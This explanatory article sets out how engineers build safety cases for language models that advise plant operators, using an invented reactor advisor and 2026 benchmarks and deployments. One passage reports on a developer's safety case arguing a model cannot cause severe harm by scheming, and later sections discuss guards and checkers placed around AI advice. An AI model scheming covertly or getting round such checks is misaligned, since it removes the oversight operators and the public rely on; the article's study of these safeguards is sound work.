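# Safety cases for language models that advise on hazardous work

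## What a safety case is and which advisors need one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that makes or runs the system writes the case, and independent assessors challenge it before the system is approved. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any critical property, such as security. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. It traces the present form, which centres on a written argument, to research in the 1990s at the University of York and the British firm Adelard.

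Since late 2024, suppliers have brought language models, the programs behind chatbots, into nuclear plants and refineries. Some of these models recommend what an operator should do next. A safety case for such a model has to cover its advice, which is a more unusual subject for a safety case than a valve or a pump.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. Claims are statements about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is anything that bears on those claims, such as test records, calculations and operating history. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. People tend to leave it out, and readers then have to guess what each test report is for.

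An invented plant will serve as an example. A chemical reactor holds a mixture that gives off heat as it reacts, and cooling water carries the heat away. If the cooling fails, the mixture warms, reacts faster and so warms faster still, which chemists call a runaway reaction. A language model, the reactor advisor, suggests to the control-room operators what to do about cooling faults. A small piece of the plant's safety case might read:

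- **Claim:** A cooling fault does not lead to a runaway reaction.
- **Context:** The reactor is making its usual product, with a trained operator on shift.
- **Strategy:** Argue that each protection works and that nothing in the control room undoes it.
- **Assumption:** The engineers have found every credible way for the cooling to fail.
- **Sub-claim 1:** If the main pump stops, the standby pump restores the flow in time. *Evidence:* start-up tests of the standby pump.
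- **Sub-claim 2:** If the flow does not return, automatic equipment stops the reaction. *Evidence:* tests of that equipment, and a calculation of how quickly the reaction dies down.
- **Sub-claim 3:** The reactor advisor's recommendations do not defeat either protection. *Evidence:* none yet.

Engineers usually draw such fragments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, developed at Adelard, labels the parts as claims, arguments and evidence. Goal Structuring Notation, developed at York, has more symbols. It puts claims ("goals") in rectangles, the strategy in a parallelogram, and references to the evidence ("solutions") in circles. The third sub-claim above would carry a hollow diamond, which marks a claim that the author has deliberately left undeveloped. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British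 engineering body, defines these terms. It describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement" and doesn't allow a goal to support itself, directly or indirectly.

SCSC states that using the notation does not make an argument true, and leaves the reader to judge whether the support is enough. The layout makes it easier for a hostile reader to find specific points to challenge. In the fragment, that reader would first challenge the assumption, since the quality of a list of faults depends on the people who drew it up, and then the third sub-claim. Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt of this kind a defeater.

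### Safety cases and rulebooks

In a safety case, the owner of a dangerous plant must show that its safeguards can cope with its particular hazards, for example that a pressure relief valve can handle the reaction it protects. The older way to regulate such a plant is to give the owner a list of rules and check that the owner has kept them. If a rule requires every relief valve to be tested once a year, an owner who does the tests has complied, even if a valve is too small for its reaction.

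*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews practice in six British industries and describes a shift over some twenty years from rule-based towards goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the owner chooses how to show that it has been met. Critics had complained that the rules created bureaucracy and held back new technology. The change also caused confusion, and companies with little experience of safety cases sometimes produced sprawling documents mainly to satisfy the regulator.

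British law requires safety cases or equivalent safety reports for high-hazard offshore and onshore petrochemical sites. The offshore rule followed the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. New defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain also need a safety case before approval, and carmakers have adopted safety cases through an international standard.

There is little evidence that safety cases make plants safer. Habli and colleagues, who work in the field, found very little research on whether the effort would do more good elsewhere, and they take seriously the view that detailed rules for each industry would work better. The argument for detailed rules is weak for language models at present, because good rules are based on long experience with one kind of machine, and nobody has that experience with language models.

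### Hazard, risk and layers of protection

A hazard is a state of the plant or task that can lead to harm if nothing stops it. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a tank of petrol poses a greater risk than a tank of water that is equally likely to overflow. No plant can eliminate risk entirely, so in Britain the owner must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Rushton and Finch (2018) explain in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that operators of major-hazard sites must show the authorities that they have taken all necessary measures, which in practice means showing that the risk is ALARP.

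The test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, and is still used by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the owner must weigh a risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it, and may decline a measure only when that sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that the owner must first subtract any savings the measure brings from the sacrifice. If a second level sensor on a petrol tank costs £30,000 and saves £10,000 in repairs, for example, its net cost is £20,000. The owner would still have to fit it if it prevented only £15,000 worth of harm, because £20,000 is not grossly out of proportion to £15,000.

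Engineers seldom rely on a single protection. They use several, called layers of protection, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. On the petrol tank, the first layer is the ordinary control that stops the pump when the tank is full. The second is an alarm that prompts an operator to close a valve. The third is a trip system, independent equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is reached, here by automatically shutting off the inflow. Engineers call each such function a safety instrumented function and measure its quality by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed.

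The numbers multiply. Suppose the ordinary control fails once in ten years, the operator misses or mishandles one alarm in ten, and the trip system fails on one demand in a hundred. The tank then overflows with a frequency of

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or once in 10,000 years. The sum holds only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the trip both read the same level gauge, a stuck gauge disables both, and the true figure is far worse. Engineers call that a common-cause failure.

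### Why an advisor fits the tradition badly

An advisor is a language model, together with its prompts, documents and tools, that recommends physical actions to a person, who decides whether to take them. That person might be a control-room operator, a maintenance engineer or a laboratory technician.

A safety case for a trip system can start from a short specification, such as "when the temperature passes this limit, open that valve within so many seconds." A tester then checks the equipment against it. The reactor advisor has no such specification, because the right advice depends on which pump has failed, what the maintenance crew took apart that morning, how far the reaction has run and many other things. If engineers could write down the right answer for every combination, they would program those answers directly and wouldn't need the model.

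The output is free text, so recognising a failure takes judgement. "Check the standby pump" and "start the standby pump" differ by one word, and either could be wrong. An unsafe recommendation is advice that would create or worsen a hazard if the operator followed it in the actual conditions. This includes advice that arrives late, omits a step or reassures when it should not. For example, a message that a temperature rise is probably due to a faulty sensor contains no instruction, but it may be very dangerous if the temperature really is rising.

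Language models also usually pick each next word partly by chance, so they can give different advice when asked the same question twice. Even with that randomness switched off, a change in the operator's phrasing can change the advice. Engineers estimate a valve's failure probability by counting failures among many near-identical valves doing the same job. They can count an advisor's failures too, but that count covers only the questions tested, and the next real fault may resemble none of them.

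An operator stands between the advisor and the plant, and may catch bad advice or ignore good advice. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, says an operator who cannot explain what the system has come up with is "obligated to turn it off". Counting the operator as another layer of protection against the advisor's mistakes would count the same person twice, because the plant already relies on the operator to respond to alarms, and the advisor now influences that response.

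In the petrol tank example, an advisor that controls no equipment can still make an overflow much more likely. If poor advice raises the operator's failure rate from one alarm in ten to one in two, the overflow frequency rises fivefold, to once in 2,000 years. If on those same occasions the advice also leads the operator to bypass the trip system as a false alarm, the trip system's factor drops out of the calculation, and the tank overflows about once in 20 years.

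### What is in use in 2026

The best-known rollout so far is in American nuclear power. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies announced on 18 August 2026 that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the US nuclear fleet. Austin told a symposium of the US nuclear regulator in March that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsors the project and the Electric Power Research Institute manages it (*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, 2026). The third body is the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

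World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two tools NIVA launched with. The Knowledge Assistant draws on regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events by meaning rather than by keyword, and lets the user ask questions about the results. Both tools had a six-month pilot, and early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

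Both tools find and explain documents. Neither controls equipment or is meant to tell an operator what to do about a fault in progress. *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and that most had accepted. That figure covers other products besides NIVA, including ones from the start-up Nuclearn that search records and speed up regulatory paperwork. The same article stressed that neither company's models "go anywhere near power plant operations".

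A third NIVA tool, for troubleshooting, would be an advisor. Austin listed "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions" among the project's first uses and scheduled the module for the second quarter of 2026. In August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. The trade journal NEI Magazine expects it to suggest likely points of failure and take plant staff through a problem step by step, with citations so that engineers can check the advice against plant records before they act. NEI Magazine also says that an earlier Atomic Canyon installation, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, proved that the AI works without dangerous errors. But the journal gives no error rate, and the installation mainly indexed documents, so even a perfect record there would be little evidence that the AI can diagnose a faulty pump.

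Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese report on AI at US reactors. But an advisor by definition leaves the decision to a person, and an accident can still follow, as it did when the tank overflowed.

The equipment maker Honeywell has been testing an assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a coker, a unit that cracks heavy oil with heat. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports that part of the assistant guides operators on alarms from more than 300 instrument points, using past events, past responses and plant diagrams. Honeywell began selling the wider product in March 2026, and ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant*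 (2026) describes it as combining site data with language models to advise operators. The power-plant supplier Emerson also markets a "virtual advisor", and its *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* says such systems can, among other things, recommend corrective actions.

Whether a tool is a search tool or an advisor therefore depends more on how it is used than on which product it is. It needs a safety case as an advisor when its output points to an action for the plant in its present state, someone may take that action without working out the answer independently, and a mistake could do serious harm. An engineer who asks NIVA how other plants dealt with a vibrating pump, when the plant has no such problem, is using it as a search tool. An operator who asks the same question while the pump is vibrating, and does what the answer describes, is using it as an advisor, whatever the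 supplier intended. Drafting a report for the regulator does not make the tool an advisor as long as someone reviews the draft before anyone acts on it.

One way to make a safety case easier is to have experts check and approve the advice before operators see it, as TotalEnergies' own experts did with the alarm guidance at Port Arthur. An assessor can then read what the experts approved and question them about it. The reactor advisor, however, composes its answer while the temperature is rising, and the operator is the first person to read it.

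## Stating the claim the case must defend

Every safety case is an argument for a single top claim. For a language model, no evidence could support the claim "the model is safe", because the same words can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. An instruction to run a machine at 100 revolutions a minute is safe while the machine's light curtain, a protective beam across the opening, is clear. If an arm is blocking the beam, following the same instruction could cause someone to lose a hand.

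Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, built a test from such cases. They paired each of 15 commands with two machine states, one that made the command safe and one that made it unsafe, and asked four language models whether to allow it. A model given only the command receives the same input both times. If it allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe one, so on average it gets exactly one of the two answers right, however capable it is. Across a wider set of 50 cases, one model scored 34% by allowing every command, and another scored 66% by denying every command, only because the set held more unsafe cases than safe ones. Given the safety rules and the machine's readings, the best model judged 13 of the 15 pairs correctly and the worst judged none correctly. The proof applies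 to any model, but the scores are a poor guide to how a leading model would do, because all four models tested were small.

Engineers have met the same difficulty with parts as simple as an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. The carmakers' safety standard lets a supplier assess a component without knowing which car it will go into. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe such an assessment of a motor, on which one of them advised. A car might have one motor per wheel, or one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, and covering every arrangement was harder than analysing an actual car.

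Some safety measures still belong in the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI safety is not a model property", objected that some measures work best inside the model and others in the system around it. For example, a model that reports when it lacks a reading is better to have at any plant. This behavior is useful support for a safety case, but it cannot be the top claim.

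### What the claim has to specify

Evidence can support a claim only if the claim specifies the advisor, its authority, its tasks, the site and an upper limit on the risk the advisor adds. If the owner leaves any part vague, a hostile reader can pick the worst interpretation.

In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining the case and found key terms unclear, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). "Severe harm" was undefined, so they had to supply a definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools,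 memory and filters around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted the case to state and justify how long it would stay valid, since AI developers are working to build some of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking.

For a plant, "this advisor" has to mean a particular version of the model with particular prompts, documents and tools, because changing any of them can change the advice. The tasks and the site determine which faults the advisor will meet and which other safeguards could keep a mistake from causing an accident. The claim should state the risk as a number over a given period. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that top-level claims often take a yes-or-no form, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable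 risk", and that in practice many of these claims cannot be made outright.

A model can have one of three levels of authority. It may inform, by explaining an alarm or finding a procedure. It may propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Or it may act within limits that engineers have set, in which case it is no longer an advisor. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses similar levels to evaluate industrial advice. It adds the sensible rule that a model's authority can shrink when, say, a sensor is suspect, but never grows because the model's output calls for it. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating and ventilation plant, found no system that acted alone on safety-critical equipment.

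The level in the safety case has to match what happens in the control room. If operators approve every proposal within two seconds, the model is in effect acting on its own, whatever the manual states.

### How words reach the plant

Advice causes harm through a series of steps. The advisor receives some readings from the plant and writes a recommendation. The operator reads it, forms a view of what is wrong, and opens a valve or leaves it shut. The plant responds, and if it responds badly, the trip system has to stop the reaction.

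System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for tracing routes like this one. The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and work out what could cause this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to the most capable AI systems. STPA is useful partly because it covers accidents in which no component failed, as Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*. For example, an advisor could correctly recommend the standby pump, and the operator could start it correctly, but the pump, working as designed, could send water down a pipe that the day shift had opened for repair.

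Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, sorts hazardous control actions into four types: a necessary command that nobody gives, an unsafe command, a command that comes too early or too late, and an action that stops too soon or goes on too long. These types suit commands, but advice also needs one for false reassurance, which contains no command. Thomas notes that accidents often occur when the controller has the wrong picture of the process. The reactor advisor can be unsafe in six ways.

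| Type of unsafe advice | Example at the reactor | Consequence if the operator follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | "Close the cooling-water return valve", when the real fault is a blocked filter | The remaining flow stops |
| Right action in the wrong state | "Start the standby pump", while its inlet valve is shut for maintenance | The pump runs dry and the operator thinks cooling is back |
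| Omission | Instructions for restarting the pump that leave out stopping the feed of fresh ingredients | The reactor makes more heat with no way to lose it |
| Delay | Correct advice to stop the feed, five minutes late | The reaction is already too fast to control |
| False reassurance | "Flow has recovered, no action needed", based on a frozen gauge | The operator turns to another alarm |
| Advice to disable a protection | "Bypass the high-temperature trip while you restart the pump" | Nothing is left to stop a runaway reaction |

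These types differ in the evidence needed to catch them. Taukoor and colleagues sorted a larger set of 209 commands by the evidence needed to judge each one. In 87 of them, the request to get round a protection was explicit in the wording, so a reader could recognise it without plant data. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for AI risks, also includes guidance that bypasses interlocks and alarms. But advice to raise the trip limit by 20 degrees, for example, can disable a protection without mentioning a bypass. Catching the right action in the wrong state requires live readings. An omission is even harder to catch, because the checker has to know what the advice should have contained.

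### Splitting the claim by hazard

No single piece of evidence can support a claim about the total risk, so engineers usually split it into one sub-claim per hazard. If the advice adds a risk of at most r₁ through the first hazard, r₂ through the second and so on, then

total added risk ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ + r(unlisted),

where the last term covers every hazard that the analysts failed to think of. The split works only on the side condition that this last term is negligible, or in other words that the hazard list is complete. Evidence about the listed hazards, however good, has no bearing on it.

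The owner can only support the side condition indirectly, with evidence about how the analysts made the list. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that AI may call for new prompts for the team, such as "is a lie" and "is biased". The six types of unsafe advice could serve as prompts too, with the team applying each one to each piece of equipment.

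Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. Analysts tend to include the machine and the people who work directly with it but overlook the organisation around them. At the reactor, a team might examine every message the advisor could send and still miss that the company has stopped keeping a process engineer on site at night now that it has an advisor.

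### Resting the case on the model or on guards

The owner also has to decide how much the argument should depend on the model giving good advice. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two approaches. The "trustworthiness" perspective bases assurance on the AI itself, through careful training, fine-tuning and examination. The "dependability" perspective relies as little as possible on the AI and surrounds it with simpler components, called guards, that check what it does. A safety case can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much its argument relies on the AI's own quality.

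They favour guards because nobody thoroughly understands why a large neural network works. Engineers rely on that kind of understanding to justify confidence in critical equipment, since testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough. Industry faced a similar problem when it wanted to use off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in critical systems, and it developed much the same methods.

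Guards work best when they need no AI themselves. If an AI-controlled drone is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can monitor its position and override the AI at the edge. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise pedestrians, which takes machine learning. A simple automatic brake doesn't need machine learning, but it responds crudely and misses many kinds of collision.

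An advisor on a reactor falls between the drone and the car. Ordinary instruments report temperatures, flows and valve positions, so a guard can determine the plant's state without AI. Interpreting the advice is harder because it is free text. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a designer can sometimes change the system to make a simple guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. The equivalent here would be to restrict the advisor to a fixed list of named pumps, valves and operations. An action checker, a guard made of fixed rules or calculations, could then compare each recommended action with the instrument readings.

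Even so, the safety case can't rely on guards alone. A rule that blocks dangerous actions doesn't catch omissions, so a wrong answer of "no action needed" may pass. Unless engineers can write rules for what every answer must contain, the case must also claim some reliability for the model. The claimed reliability should be modest, and the owner should have measured it on the plant's own faults.

### York's BIG argument

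*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the University of York, offers a template for fitting such pieces together. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument starts with society and works down to the model.

The argument begins with an ethical top claim, that the benefits, the remaining risk and any limits on people's autonomy are shared fairly among everyone the system affects. The owner has to rule out unacceptable combinations, such as risk without benefit for one group. For the reactor, the owner has to ask what people living next to the plant gain from quicker fault-finding.

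The next claim is that the system as a whole is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Habli and colleagues divide this claim into safety inside the conditions the designers planned for and safety outside them, then divide it again by hazard and set requirements for each one. Their example is a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires, where the hazards are a missed fire and an alert for a fire that does not exist. To control the risk of a missed fire, the service must detect 95% of the active fires its instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. For false alerts, it must do no worse than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Habli and colleagues attach a separate confidence argument to the hazard list, covering how people generated, reviewed and updated it. The side condition about completeness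 belongs in that argument.

The safety case must then claim that the model satisfies its share of the system's requirements. A hazard on the ward can lead to a specific change in training, as it did for a program that learned to recommend drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden large changes of dose can injure the patient. Clinicians made such changes in 3% of cases, but the program recommended them in 35%. The researchers changed what the program learned from, added a penalty for sudden changes and retrained it. This reduced the figure to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate.

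The last module applies to general-purpose models, including the language models that suppliers build advisors on. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with it or that controls reduce the risk. If the advisor searches plant documents, the argument for that setup belongs with the purpose-specific model.

The template is harder to use for an advisor than for the sepsis program, because a chemical company that rents a language model cannot retrain it with a new penalty and depends on the developer for evidence. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the decision of a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component,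 and that the developers of the most capable models do not currently provide one. For now, a plant owner has to leave much of that module empty and compensate with tests and guards.

### The criticism of AI developers' safety cases

The safety cases that AI researchers and developers publish may not be the kind a plant needs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and concluded that it uses the term "safety case" but neglects much of the engineering behind it.

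Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of developers' safety arguments. Developers tend to argue, when a model is ready for release, that tests have found nothing dangerous in it, whereas engineers build the argument from the start of design and maintain it until the system is retired. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions throughout their development, Feakins and colleagues write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

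They also find the hazard analysis too limited. One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A runaway reaction that killed three operators would fall far below that threshold, so even a flawless safety case built on this framework would be of almost no use to the reactor's owner. Some published arguments also leave out reasoning. One sketch cites evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim.

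The criticism has limits, and the paper acknowledges some of them. It accepts that developers' testing methods are rigorous and that several papers briefly mention the rest of a model's life. It also expects many quantitative engineering methods to work poorly on systems this unpredictable. Habli helped write both this paper and the BIG argument, so the paper partly argues for his own group's approach.

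Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the criticism. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed DeepMind's case externally, support part of it. They also found no adequate hazard analysis and no description of the system and its surroundings, though they blame the state of the field more than DeepMind. They could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. If it was a research sketch, it would be harsh to fault it for lacking a full engineering history. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, raises a different objection. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

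The complaint about timing applies only partly to a plant. Its owner had no say in how the developer trained the model and can't document those decisions. But the owner chooses the documents, tools, level of authority, guards and operator training, and can address all of these in the safety case from the first design meeting.

### The reactor advisor's claim

The reactor advisor is a purchased language model that receives the plant's procedures and live readings. It advises on cooling faults in one reactor. It may propose actions for approval but is not connected to any pump or valve. An action checker compares each recommendation with the readings before the operator sees it, and a separate trip system activates at high temperature. An accident here means a runaway reaction. All the figures are invented.

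| Quantity | Value | What the figure takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in abnormal conditions | 200 a year | Operators do not consult it more as they get used to it |
| Recommendations that are unsafe | 2% | Next year's faults resemble those behind the estimate |
| Unsafe recommendations that the action checker misses | 10% on average | The average is a fair guide to the dangerous cases |
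| Unsafe recommendations reaching the operator that the operator follows | Half | Operators stay as sceptical as they are now |
| Failures of the trip system | 1 in 100 demands | Nobody has bypassed it |
| Tolerable rate of accidents from the advice | 0.001 a year | People accept one accident in 1,000 years from this source |

The example also assumes, pessimistically, that every unsafe recommendation the operator follows leads to a demand on the trip system. The top of the argument, in words, is as follows.

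- Top claim: the advisor's recommendations on cooling faults add no more than 0.001 accidents a year at this reactor.
- Context: the reactor is making its usual product with a trained operator on shift, and the model, its documents and the plant are as the assessors saw them.
- Strategy: argue separately about each hazard that advice could create or worsen.
- Side condition: the list of hazards is complete.
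- Hazard 1: the reactor stays without cooling. The sub-claims are that unsafe advice is rare, that the action checker stops most of it, that the operator rejects some of the rest, and that the trip system works when needed.
- Hazard 2: fresh ingredients enter the reactor while it cannot lose heat. The same four sub-claims apply, with their own evidence.
- Hazard 3: the trip system is out of action when the reactor needs it. The sub-claim is that no operator can bypass it on the advisor's word.

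Hazard 3 needs a separate argument because a bypassed trip system drops out of the calculation, as it did for the petrol tank.

The word "add" in the top claim covers accidents that the advice causes, without subtracting those it prevents. Claiming a net benefit would require good records of how operators handled cooling faults before they had the advisor, and few plants have enough serious faults for that. An omission counts as a cause if the operator would have taken the missing step without help. Even if the risk is within the limit, British law would still require the owner to keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

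The 2% is the only place in the table where the owner takes credit for the model. Under a pure dependability argument, the owner would have to replace it with 100%, treating every recommendation as unsafe, and rely on the checker, the operator and the trip system to meet the limit.

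## What tests of the advice can show

The owner of the reactor advisor puts its rate of unsafe recommendations at 2%. A hostile reader will ask for the source of that figure, which has to be testing. Several published tests examine how models handle hazardous work. They cannot establish the rate for one plant's cooling faults, but they show which mistakes models make and how much a score depends on the form of the question.

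### Laboratory safety questions

LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, tests what models know about laboratory hazards. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. The scenarios expand into thousands of open-ended tasks in which the model has to identify hazards or predict the consequences of an action. The models tested did better on the multiple-choice questions than on the scenarios, and none scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

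Those scores are a poor guide to current models. Zhou and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2025 and tested models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, objects that some of the models were "from a previous era" by the time the paper appeared.

A finding about documents may hold for longer. Zhou and colleagues gave the models passages from official safety guidance to consult, and most of the models became less accurate. Their explanation is that correct but general passages can crowd out the small details in a question that decide the answer. If a scenario mentions in passing that a fume hood is switched off, a model may overlook it after reading three pages on storing solvents. The commentary suggests that the model should answer first, then look up the guidance and reconcile the two. Newer models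 may cope better, but the reactor advisor reads the plant's procedures every time it answers, so the owner has to test it with those procedures attached rather than testing the model alone.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores depend on the form of the question. It gave 33 models two tests based on 164 laboratory tasks recorded with a robot's cameras. The first test was multiple-choice. In the second, "semi-open" test, the model had to pick out the unsafe features of the scene, explain the danger and write a plan. Scores were an average of 32 percentage points lower on the second test. GPT-5.2 dropped from 76.4 to 53.7 and Gemini 3 Pro from 77.1 to 52.6, while people with relevant training dropped only from 92.0 to 87.3.

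The first score is the share of correct answers, while the second averages several measures, some of which penalise any departure from the experts' own list of hazards. This difference in scoring can't explain most of the models' drop, because people's scores fell by less than five points under the same scoring. Multiple-choice scores also didn't rank the models reliably. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2 on the multiple-choice questions, but 41.7 and 51.2 on the semi-open ones.

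The most worrying result for an advisor is how often the models gave false reassurance. In the more dangerous scenes, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk 32.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 22.9%, compared with 5.5% for people.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 756 questions that experienced chemists and materials scientists wrote from real laboratory records. A model might be given a photograph of a flask or an instrument's screen, along with the purpose of the experiment, and asked what to do next. Each answer earned zero to three points. The eight models earned between 28.8% and 45.8% of the available points, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest.

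The best model's score of 45.8% means little without human scores to compare it with, because the marking is severe. On a subset of 100 questions, five participants at PhD level averaged 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. The 45.8% therefore does not mean that the best model gives bad advice more than half the time. A high overall score also does not guarantee good safety advice. On the questions about experimental safety, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.9%, ten points behind GPT-5.5.

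Experts who examined the mistakes of the three best models found that 40.0% came from misreading the evidence and 35.8% from drawing a conclusion that did not fit it. In one task, the right way to sample a mixture of solid and liquid was to stir it and draw off some of both. A model instead proposed removing the solid and analysing only the clear liquid, a standard procedure that was wrong here. When Li and colleagues swapped the pictures for ones from other experiments, the models' average score on the 100 questions fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models kept about half their marks with the wrong pictures, which suggests that generic, plausible advice earns a good deal of credit even under strict marking.

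### A simulated chemical plant

These laboratory tests measure judgement at one moment, but handling a cooling fault takes a series of decisions while the plant keeps changing. Alhazmi (2026), who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested models under those conditions in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. The study used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant on which control engineers have compared their methods since the 1990s.

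The test has 13 scenarios. In five, the plant's basic controls are sufficient, and the right response is to do nothing. In another five, a disturbance raises the reactor pressure until the plant trips. In the last three, the plant has to switch to a different grade of product, and the basic controls can't handle the change. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different random instrument noise, which made 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. An episode counted as a success if the plant neither tripped nor shut down.

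The model received a summary of the readings when an alarm sounded and at regular intervals. It then named a cause from a list of twelve entries and chose one of five actions: adjust a setpoint within limits, switch on one of two protective control schemes, run a prepared procedure such as a 25% production cut, do nothing, or shut the plant down. It could also try an action on a forecasting simulator first. A program checked each choice before it took effect, but no person did, so the model had more authority than an advisor.

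| What supervised the plant | Episodes within limits | Dangerous episodes in which it found the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 of 39 | does not diagnose |
| Advanced control designed by engineers | 39 of 39 | does not diagnose |
| A fixed table of rules | 39 of 39 | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort | 39 of 39 | 15 of 15 |

The model's 39 out of 39 is impressive because it had no special training for the plant, but the rule table did just as well. Alhazmi wrote the table from general alarm-handling practice without tuning it to the scenarios. It cut production when the pressure became critical and switched on the standing protections when alarms persisted. As Alhazmi acknowledges, switching on protections that the basic controls leave off is enough to survive the five dangerous scenarios. An assessor can read a page of rules, so an owner should check whether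 one would do the same job before citing a result like this in a safety case.

The model's advantage was in finding the cause. Misra and colleagues recommend judging a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it, and the rule table shows why, since it usually acted well without identifying the cause. That may be good enough for a controller, but an advisor's diagnosis matters more because the operator uses it to decide what to do next. However, the model's score of 15 out of 15 overstates how well it would have informed an operator. Alhazmi counted an episode as correct if the model named the right cause at any of up to twelve consultations. The model often named wrong causes first, and its final diagnosis was right in fewer than 15 episodes.

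#### What the checks contributed

The checking program had two parts. One compared each action with fixed limits, and the other simulated the next six hours and could veto most kinds of action if they looked likely to trip the plant. In the original run, the veto was never used, and the fixed limits stopped only three proposals, all at or just beyond a limit. Alhazmi then repeated the 39 episodes without the veto, and again with no checks at all. The plant stayed within its limits every time, so the good decisions were the model's own.

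Even when Alhazmi removed the checks, the model still had to choose from a menu, so it could not open a valve directly or invent a procedure. Because the reactor advisor writes free text, this result can't show that the advisor would be safe without an action checker.

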